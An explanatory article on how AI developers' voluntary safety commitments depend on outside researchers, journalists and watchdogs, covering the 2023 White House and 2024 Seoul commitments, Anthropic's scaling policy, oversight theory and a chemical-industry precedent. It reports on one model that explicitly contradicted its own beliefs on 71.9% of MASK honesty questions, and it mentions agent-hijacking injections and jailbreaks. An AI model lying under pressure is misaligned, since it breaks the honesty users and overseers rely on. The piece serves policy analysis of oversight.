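# How AI developers' safety commitments rely on outside researchers, journalists and watchdogs to find failures

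## What have AI companies promised, and who is meant to check?

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI developers about how they will test, secure, release and monitor their models. Most concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. The best-known sets date from 2023 and 2024, when governments got the leading companies to put promises in writing. Many of the companies have since published longer documents of their own. Nearly all of these commitments are voluntary. Laws in California and the European Union now refer to some of the documents, but for most of the promises, no regulator or auditor is responsible for checking whether the company kept them.

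A company can't be held to account for a broken promise until somebody notices it. Sometimes an employee does. A company has internal accountability to the extent that people and procedures inside it have the duty and the power to find failures, report them and correct them. Outside detection is the discovery of failures by people the developer neither employs nor hired to look, such as academics, reporters, victims of the failure, and watchdogs, meaning nonprofits or individuals who monitor companies uninvited. The stronger claim of substitution is that outside detection now stands in for internal accountability, so that failures would have stayed unfound or undisclosed if no outsider had noticed them. This may be true in some cases and not others, and judging it starts with what the companies promised and whom, if anyone, they named to check.

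### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, keeps a copy of the fact sheet as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The exact terms are in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

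The companies made eight commitments. They promised to red-team their models, which means having staff and outsiders attack them to find dangerous behaviour, with attention to weapons, cyberattacks and whether a model can copy itself. They also promised to guard the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model himself. Four other commitments cover sharing information, marking AI-generated images and sound, researching societal risks, and working on problems such as climate change. The remaining two, on public reports and on outside discovery of flaws, matter most for who checks.

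The commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier that summer, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended all the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

Under the sixth commitment, the companies publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. The report should cover the company's safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. It should also include results on dangerous capabilities, as far as the company can responsibly disclose them. The report is usually a system card, which some companies call a model card, published with the model to describe its tests and safeguards. The developer writes the card and decides what to leave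 out on the grounds of responsible disclosure.

The fourth commitment is headed "Incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". The companies recognise that weaknesses may remain "even after robust red-teaming", and commit to setting up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes to incent the responsible disclosure of weaknesses" or to adding AI systems to their existing bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay people who report flaws. The fact sheet uses a softer verb, "facilitating" discovery, and gives the reason that some issues may persist after release.

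From the beginning, the companies told the public that their own tests would miss things and that they wanted outsiders to find some of them. But under this clause, the outsiders' task is to find flaws in the models. They can claim a bounty for showing that a model gives out dangerous instructions, but not for showing that the company skipped its red-teaming or left a bad result out of a system card.

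On the day of the announcement, the Associated Press reported that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. PBS News ran the report as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). In the full text, the companies assigned nobody to verify any of the eight commitments. Two months later, eight more companies joined in a second round and also promised to help outsiders find vulnerabilities, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

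Google and OpenAI have acted on the bounty clause. Google extended its bug bounty to generative AI, saying in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* that outside security researchers can help it find novel vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* covers problems beyond ordinary security bugs, such as text planted by an attacker that reliably hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak data. OpenAI's own teams sort the submissions.

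### Seoul, May 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the next set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. The first sixteen signatories were the seven that had first signed the White House commitments, plus Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), dates from 21 May 2024, and the government added further signatories in February 2025. In its press release, the UK government presented the commitments as building on the American ones, and the signatories reaffirmed the White House list almost item by item, including the incentives for third parties to find problems.

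The new element was the safety framework, a document in which a developer sets danger thresholds for its own models and says what it will do when a model reaches one. The signatories agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company commits to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how it will keep risks below them, and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot.

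The companies promised more about checking than they had in Washington. In paragraph VI they commit to internal accountability and governance frameworks, with roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. In paragraph VII they agree to tell the public how they are implementing the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They also agree to share further detail with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, "as appropriate". In paragraph VIII each company undertakes to explain "how, if at all, external actors", such as governments, academics, civil society and the public, take part in assessing the risks of its models, the adequacy of its framework, and its adherence to that framework.

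The word "adherence" matters most because it refers to keeping the promise, which the White House text did not address. But "if at all" greatly weakens the commitment. A company that truthfully explained that no outsider had any part in checking its adherence would still have met the terms of paragraph VIII.

In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025), its progress report for the French summit, OpenAI did what is usual: it reviewed its own progress and affirmed that it remained committed. It already had a framework, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, and Anthropic had published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The Seoul summit turned publishing such frameworks from the practice of a few companies into something like an industry norm.

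### How a threshold is supposed to trigger a safeguard

In a safety framework, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of capability. According to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, companies typically have internal teams carry this out in two stages. The teams first test whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has, they apply safeguards, test whether the safeguards work, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

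Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, includes a threshold for chemical and biological weapons of known types. A model reaches it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it with potentially catastrophic results. If Anthropic's evaluators test a new model and conclude that it could, the company must keep protections around it at least as strong as those it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include classifiers, which are separate filters that screen for dangerous exchanges, and controlled exemptions for trusted users such as legitimate researchers. They also include security controls, as well as red-teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence to catch jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Internal experts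 write up the evidence on the model and its protections in a Risk Report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination.

Each step requires judgement, and even the first, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, is difficult. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will settle that question. In February 2026 it had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic reported on its page of policy updates that the model had not, but said that the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a separate report on sabotage risk partly for that reason. Readers of these documents can follow and question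 Anthropic's reasoning, but they cannot redo the assessment without the model and the internal evidence.

Risk Reports are newer than system cards, which accompany model releases. A Risk Report comes out every three to six months, covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and should explain why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic also has to report goals it missed and cases in which its practice departed from the previous report, which amounts to a promise to disclose some of its own failures.

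### Who checks Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's own people do most of the checking. The Responsible Scaling Officer implements the policy, approves relevant deployment decisions and receives reports of noncompliance, so the same person helps make decisions and hears complaints about them. To get around this, Anthropic lets staff report anonymously and go to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer. At least one board member must receive any complaint about the officer. The company promises to investigate reports, protect the people who make them from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. At least 200 employees see an unredacted version of each Risk Report.

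The promises are weaker on informing the public. If Anthropic confirms a breach of its policy that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board but only "may provide public notice". About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not assess substantive outcomes, and the clause describing it does not include a promise to publish it.

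Anthropic says it will "work toward" regular outside review of its Risk Reports, a practice it treats as an experiment. It commits to a full review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is also "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable, roughly, if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if automated research has helped to double the pace of AI progress. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes this as a very high bar. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust decides whether a report counts as significantly redacted. Under rules in force since April 2026, the Trust, a separate body within Anthropic's governance, can also demand an outside review on its own initiative and must approve the reviewer.

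Once a review happens, the rules for it are fairly strong. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. They see nearly all of the report and address whether the redactions are reasonable. They may publish anything except confidential details, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. The timing is weaker, because reviewers receive the report within a week of its going to the board and the Trust, when the chief executive and the officer have normally already approved it. Anthropic then asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes to move the outside review earlier, and may require this in future.

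Anthropic has gone well beyond this minimum in practice. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and had already reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. METR will publish its results. Anthropic said it was giving this access because it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, since some information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It also pointed to a White House accord from the previous month, in which companies pledged to partner with independent auditors or evaluators.

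According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report, needs approval before it publishes. Reuters also reported experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

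Anthropic raises a similar worry in its own policy. It writes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. But the policy does not provide for a checker chosen independently of Anthropic. Since a rewrite in February 2026, it has also held the company to a lower safety standard than the one Anthropic recommends for the whole industry.

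### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The researchers based their 65 weighted criteria on what industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance expect of risk management. The criteria fall into four groups: finding risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. The researchers scored every company on every criterion. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so other people can dispute the scores one at a time.

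Stelling and colleagues allow for the possibility that a low score could simply reflect a young industry that does not yet look like an old one. They therefore calculate a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get if it adopted, on each criterion, the best practice that any of the twelve has already committed to.

| Group of criteria | Median company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
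| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The gap is widest in governance, the group that covers who decides and who verifies. Novelty is also a weaker excuse here than elsewhere, because a company can copy an internal audit function from a bank, while nobody has a settled method for estimating the risk that an AI system escapes control. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer; OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not. Stelling and colleagues described independent oversight mechanisms as "largely absent".

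Stelling and colleagues also looked at how the companies word their promises. For major steps such as a pause in development, most companies wrote that they "may consider" the step or would take it "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Vague wording matters to an outside checker as much as the lack of an auditor does, because if a company promises to act "as appropriate" and then does nothing, an outsider who finds out cannot show a breach. They conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for a company's own work on risk than for helping others hold it to account.

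The authors caution that what a company documents may not be what it does. They scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality, and the scoring involved subjective judgement. A company may have a strict internal audit that it never mentions, or may describe one that hardly functions, so "largely absent" is more safely read as "largely undocumented". The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. But a check that nobody outside the company can see gives the public no reason for confidence, however well it works, and the documents are good evidence of what outsiders can see.

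### The companies' own view

In an August 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum makes the developers' case for keeping outsiders in a supporting role. It says outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes and corporate governance, and that its members use them "where appropriate". The Forum sees three uses for them. Assessors can confirm the developer's work, for example by rerunning a test whose result fell just short of a threshold. They can apply different methods, including attacks on the safeguards, to see whether the developer's conclusion still holds. They can also supply expertise and capacity that the developer lacks, as in highly specialised or classified fields.

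Some of the reasoning is strong. Internal teams know their systems best, and an outside team with a few weeks of access would be a poor substitute for a competent safety department. Few organisations can do outside assessments securely and well, and their results are difficult to compare because the field has no agreed technical standards.

The argument assumes that the department exists and has power, but Stelling and colleagues mostly failed to find this in writing. The Forum's report is also narrow in scope. It leaves out broader auditing and regulatory compliance, and its three uses concern what models can do, how well safeguards hold and whether a developer's conclusions follow from its evidence. Within that scope, an assessor could confirm every result in a system card without learning that the company had promised to publish the card earlier, or had promised a further test and dropped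 it. The developer also decides when an assessment is appropriate and how deep it goes.

### Four kinds of checker

The commitments leave room for four kinds of people to check, who differ in what they can see and who gives them access.

Internal staff see the most. They can read the logs and the unredacted report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer can block a release. But staff depend on the company for their pay, and their findings become public only if the company publishes them or someone leaks them.

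Evaluators who work with a developer, some of them without a fee, see what a contract or an access agreement allows. METR's team at Anthropic sees a great deal and can publish without a veto, while SecureBio sees one chapter and needs approval to publish. In each case, the developer granted the access and can refuse it next time.

Government bodies could have legal powers that nobody else has, but the Seoul commitments give them a weaker role, in which they receive the information that a company considers appropriate to share.

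The uninvited outsiders are academics, reporters, watchdogs and victims. They don't need a company's permission to look for failures, so a company can't drop them as it can drop an invited tester. They work from released models, published documents, what insiders tell them and, if an AI agent has attacked them, their own server logs.

People who enter bug bounties fall somewhere between hired evaluators and uninvited outsiders. The company doesn't choose them individually, but it sets the target, the rules and the prize. Their finds count as outside detection, but they also show that someone at the company thought a search was worth paying for. Companies can try to reduce their need for this help. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match or beat all its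 bounty participants together. Anthropic declared the goal complete in October 2026, after making its own comparison between an automated system and the bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters since April. If that comparison is right, Anthropic needs outsiders less for finding this one kind of flaw.

### A test for substitution

Outsiders substitute for a company's own checks when, without them, the company would not have found a failure or would not have disclosed it. If the company found and disclosed the failure unprompted but corrected it only under pressure, outsiders helped but did not substitute for the people whose job was to notice it.

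Anthropic has found and disclosed some of its failures without relying on outsiders. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under its safety policy and published four shortfalls. It had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and it had changed its tests for autonomy without the policy update that one reading of the rules required. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to establish a safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged the risk from all four minimal. An outsider could hardly have discovered the three-day delay. It is less clear how well the company corrected the shortfalls. It dealt with the late evaluations partly by lengthening the interval from three months to six. That may well have been sensible, since Anthropic argued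 that haste made the tests worse, but it also made the promise easier to keep.

In other cases, the company and an outsider both play a part. When an employee knows of a failure, management stays silent and a reporter publishes it, the company found the failure and an outsider disclosed it. When a victim raises the alarm while the company is already investigating, the failure may become public a few weeks sooner than it otherwise would have. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the outsider, so the best evidence that the company would have found the failure anyway is an internal alert or board report dated before the outsider's message. A company's later assurance that it was about to find the problem is much weaker evidence.

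A tally of known failures by who found them will overstate the share found by outsiders, because it leaves out failures that a company's staff caught and fixed but the company never published. Nobody outside the companies can say how large the overstatement is. If a company had promised to report such failures, failing to report them is also a breach, which outsiders have almost no way to detect.

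## Why might outside detection be expected to work?

Some political scientists have argued that waiting for outsiders to report failures is a sensible way to supervise an organisation that knows far more about its work than its supervisors do. Their argument comes from studying the United States Congress, which passes laws and leaves federal agencies to carry them out. Members of Congress can't follow everything an agency does, much as the public can't follow what happens inside an AI company.

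### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators look for misconduct themselves by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing agencies in the field and holding hearings. In fire-alarm oversight, they leave the watching to citizens and interest groups and respond when somebody complains. Legislators still have to set this system up. In an MIT lecture, *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik says they can give citizens and interest groups access to information, standing to challenge agencies in court, and help in acting together.

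In *Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins later restated why legislators would rather wait for others to raise the alarm. They spend little time looking for trouble, and when trouble reaches them, they know it matters to voters and can take credit for fixing it. A problem they found on patrol might interest nobody and so win them no votes. Interest groups also supply most of the time and money needed to watch agencies. McCubbins thinks fire alarms are also likely to be better at making agencies comply, and he cites research showing that they are the most common form of congressional oversight.

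Complaints have this effect only if agencies have something to fear from them. Congress can overturn an agency's decision with a new law or deny it funding, so officials try to avoid provoking it. Congress also made agencies easier to watch through the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires them to announce that they are considering an issue, invite comments, and link their decisions to the evidence. The voluntary AI commitments give outsiders some documents to read, but give no one a comparable power to penalise a company.

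Fire alarms also work better for some problems than for others. McCubbins observes that legislators lose little politically by overlooking diffuse groups that do not take part, even when those groups' interests are at stake. This is a weakness in a safety system, though it may suit a legislator who wants to be re-elected. If a company skips a test for a rare catastrophic risk, there may be nobody to complain, because nobody has been hurt yet. Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998), in *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, argue that regulators' decisions become biased and inconsistent when their political supervisors receive signals too coarse for the complexity of what is being regulated.

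### Which complaints to believe

A supervisor who relies on complaints has to work out which of them are true. *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) compares three ways for a legislator to learn what an agency is doing. She can monitor it directly, which takes a lot of time. She can ask the agency, whose staff know the most but may be reluctant to share what they know. Or she can listen to informed third parties, which takes little effort, but they may mislead her for their own reasons. An AI developer's system card is like the agency's own report, because the developer knows the most about its system but may be reluctant to share what it knows.

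In their mathematical model, the third party tells the legislator whether a proposed policy is better or worse for her than the existing one, and he can lie. She can learn from his message if he expects a penalty for lying, if he probably wants the same outcome she does, or if somebody else is likely to check what he says. She can also learn from actions that take substantial resources, since an agency wouldn't spend them on proposing a trivial change. If none of these conditions holds, his message is useless to her. Rivalry between informants helps because each wants to protect his reputation from an opponent who would like to damage it.

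Some reports about AI are easy to believe because outsiders can check them. When a researcher publishes a jailbreak, anyone with access to the model can try it, so people will soon find out if it doesn't work. A claim that a company skipped an internal test is much harder to check because the company holds the records.

### Independence, numbers and reputation

Uninvited outsiders are also more independent than staff or hired evaluators, who rely on the company for pay or access. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study of the chemical industry, King and Lenox suggest that "informed outsiders" may be needed to administer sanctions so that assessments are unbiased. But these outsiders must also be able to investigate individual firms, which they expect to be difficult.

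Outside detection might also work because there are many more people outside a company than inside it, with a wider range of skills. Suppose, for illustration, that each tester independently has a 5% chance of finding a certain flaw. Ten testers would have about a 40% chance of finding it (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and fifty would have about a 92% chance. The gain is smaller if everyone tries the same few tricks, so differences in skill matter as much as numbers. Adding testers doesn't help if the failure is that the company never ran a test, because people who can only use the released model can't discover that.

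Security bug bounties put this argument into practice. A company pays for flaws rather than hours of work, and it hears from people it would never have thought to hire. A bounty also gives outsiders a legitimate way to report what they find. But it only pays for the kinds of flaw the company has asked about.

Finally, a company may keep its safety promises because it fears embarrassment. If it breaks one, it could lose customers, recruits or goodwill among legislators, even if no law penalises the breach. This is probably the most important argument for relying on outsiders to check voluntary commitments, since publicity is often the only penalty they can impose.

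### Four conditions and a chain of probabilities

These arguments depend on four conditions. The failure has to leave a trace that outsiders can see. Someone able to recognise it has to be looking. That person's report has to reach somebody who must act on it, such as a regulator with a legal duty or an executive who answers to the board. And the consequence has to outweigh what the company gained from the breach.

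If any of these conditions fails, the company gets away with the breach. The probability that it doesn't is therefore a product:

P(breach ends up costing more than it gained) = P(trace) × P(search) × P(report) × P(consequence)

Each factor is the probability of one step given that the earlier steps have happened. P(search), for example, is the chance that an able outsider finds a failure that has left a visible trace. The table below shows some cases with invented numbers.

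| Invented case | Trace | Search | Report | Consequence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Outsiders find every visible failure | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Failure seldom leaves a trace | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Failure seldom leaves a trace, all else perfect | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

With the starting values, each step has at least an even chance of succeeding, yet the company ends up worse off for only about one breach in eight. The product of the factors can never be higher than the lowest one. If only a tenth of failures leave a trace, better researchers, faster regulators and heavier fines together can't raise the result above 10%. Improving the least likely step also usually helps most. Adding 0.1 to the starting search factor raises the product from 0.12 to 0.144, while adding 0.1 to the report factor raises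 it only to 0.135.

The third factor depends partly on who has to prove what. McCubbins compares two American laws to show how much this matters. Under the drug law of 1938, as amended, a manufacturer has to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove that a new chemical was hazardous before regulating it. When McCubbins wrote, the agency had regulated none of the roughly 50,000 chemicals potentially within its reach, except those it deemed an imminent risk. Relying on outside detection similarly leaves outsiders to prove that a company broke its promise, though the company has most of the evidence.

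### When does the risk of exposure deter?

The chain describes what happens after a breach, but outside scrutiny would be more useful if it prevented breaches. A company that cares only about money will keep an inconvenient promise if

q × F > G

where q is the probability that outsiders catch the breach and get it to somebody who must act, F is the penalty, and G is the gain from breaking the promise. With the invented numbers above, q is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the company gains $10 million by releasing a model before finishing its tests, the penalty has to exceed about $42 million to deter it. A penalty of $20 million would make the company regret the breaches that outsiders caught, but it would still come out ahead on average, because the expected penalty is only $4.8 million.

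Reputational loss adds another term. It is also easier to trigger than a formal penalty, because a journalist can publish a story whether or not any official is obliged to act on it. If r is the probability of publicity and R is the loss that follows, the condition becomes

q × F + r × R > G

Suppose that the discoverer always publishes, so r is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and that R is $20 million. The expected cost of a breach rises from $4.8 million to $10.8 million, just above the gain, so the company does better by keeping its promise. Outside scrutiny might work this way even where formal penalties are small.

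But reputational loss may not fall on the company that caused it. King and Lenox describe reputation as shared across an industry, since the public often can't tell one firm from another. Lenox (2004) argues in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often bears the cost when firms fail to regulate themselves, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others. If half of the $20 million loss falls on competitors, the offender's expected cost drops to $7.8 million and the breach becomes profitable again.

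Fear of publicity can also make failures harder to find, because a company that expects bad press from every failure it records has a reason to record fewer. This lowers the first factor in the chain. The inequality also applies only to deliberate choices. An engineer who accidentally misconfigures a test isn't weighing a gain against a penalty, although a company that fears exposure may spend more on preventing such mistakes.

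### Why there is too little scrutiny

Outside scrutiny is what economists call a public good, because once someone publishes a finding, everyone can use it, including people who contributed nothing. Suppose that ten organisations would each gain $20,000 from knowing whether an AI company had kept a certain promise, and that finding out costs $50,000. The check is worth $200,000 to them as a group, but none of them would gain by paying for it alone, and each would prefer that somebody else did. McCubbins reports that Louis Fisher made the same point about Congress, where individual members lack an incentive to do oversight because its benefits are collective. Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on outsiders to report problems, shifts the work and expense of watching from legislators to those outsiders.

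People sometimes pay for a public good on their own. King and Lenox draw on the economist Mancur Olson's idea that one member of a group may value a shared benefit enough to bear more than its share of the cost. In the chemical industry, that member might be a large company such as Du Pont. For AI, it might be a foundation that cares greatly about catastrophic risk. Others watch companies for their own benefit, such as newspapers seeking readers or academics seeking publications. These rewards favour striking discoveries. A reporter gains far more from exposing one broken promise than from confirming that a company kept many others, so routine checking is likely to be the scarcest kind.

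### A precedent from the chemical industry

The chemical industry tried for years to run a safety programme that relied on promises and peer pressure. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands and damaged the reputation of chemical firms everywhere. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989, the industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the programme, called Responsible Care, and required all its members to adopt it.

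The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. Like many AI safety frameworks, the codes left companies a lot of discretion. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but did not say by how much. King and Lenox note that a firm could meet it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the result, but nobody outside had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the time King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

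King and Lenox asked whether such a programme could work through shame, shared values and the exchange of good practice, or whether firms would join to improve their reputation and then do little. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

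King and Lenox found that firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known firms. After 1990, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was fairly small, at 0.045 on a measure of yearly improvement whose standard deviation was about 0.4. It was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm with itself over time, but that comparison relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others. A cautious reading is that the study found no sign that membership helped, and some weaker evidence that members did worse.

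The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but the improvement sped up after 1990 mainly among firms outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn the attention of campaigners and other outsiders to the firms that hadn't joined.

In a later working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt more directly with the problem that firms choose whether to join. They looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, local rules might force a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which would make membership cheaper for the whole company without directly affecting its plant in Louisiana. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to output, which they approximated by number of employees.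 In several versions of the analysis, toxicity-weighted air pollution on this measure was 7–9% higher at members' plants than at comparable plants, enough to cancel about a year of the average decline. Research on voluntary pollution programmes in general is more divided. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list some studies that found them quite effective and others that found them useless or harmful.

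The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a more encouraging result for accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a set of slides on their research, they estimate that Responsible Care prevented about three serious accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69%. A serious accident here means one that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. The evidence is weaker than the size of the effect suggests, because the result is significant only at the 10% level and depends on the correction for which firms joined. In the raw data, members had more accidents than non-members.

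If the result is right, the deterrence inequality helps explain it. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that safer plants saved companies money on liability and insurance, and that managers could make them safer largely by being more attentive. Reducing pollution often required expensive new equipment and brought little profit, since several of the pollutants were unregulated. Companies may have neglected their promise to reduce pollution, which needed outside enforcement, while keeping the safety promise that served their own interests.

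King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that the scholar Joseph Rees credits with greatly reducing the risk of nuclear accidents. A federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backed the institute. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

King and Lenox, two uninvited academics, found no sign that Responsible Care, a celebrated voluntary programme, was reducing pollution. The industry had to answer them, and in 2002 it pointed out that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a later study of accidents, records that all participants needed independent certification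 from 2005. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his research with Lenox with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. The programme was already moving towards outside verification when they published, so they may have hastened the change rather than caused it.

King and Lenox could investigate the programme because federal law required chemical plants to report their emissions to the Toxic Release Inventory every year, whether or not they were members. They warn that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many other industries. The voluntary AI commitments don't create anything like this inventory, so outsiders have no common set of figures for comparing companies.

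## Who found that published promises had been broken or weakened?

In the best-documented cases of AI companies apparently breaking their safety promises, outsiders made the accusation after comparing what a company promised in its safety framework with what it reported in the system card for its next model. The Midas Project, a small watchdog, does this systematically. It tracks changes to companies' safety policies, and possible violations of them, on a site called Watchtower. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's findings on OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. This is the accuser's account, but readers can check much of it against the companies' documents, which show that it is wrong in places.

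### xAI's honesty threshold

The clearest case is xAI, which agreed at the Seoul summit to publish a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025. Its *RMF Draft* (2025), dated 10 February, had placeholders instead of thresholds. For a test of practical virology skills, for example, xAI gave the threshold as "X% (e.g. 15%)". It intended to choose the benchmarks and set the thresholds in a future version. The Midas Project noted that the draft applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development", according to the news article *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*. xAI published the complete framework on 20 August, which Gallagher counts as six months late.

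In that framework, xAI (2025) said it would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK. Testers ask the model a question neutrally to learn what it believes, then ask again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has consistent beliefs and explicitly contradicts them.

Six days later, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), for a model that writes code. The model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%. xAI wrote that this did not raise serious concerns, because it had made the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general-purpose assistant. xAI suggested that its safety training might be partly responsible, since the training had taught the model to answer any question that didn't clearly aim at a prohibited activity. xAI did not mention the threshold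 in the card, although Gallagher describes the company as claiming that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model.

The framework contains no exception for coding models. xAI also acknowledged in the card that people could use the model for general chat, which it gave as its reason for running the honesty test. Gallagher adds that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts as an agent, as coding models do, than when it only talks.

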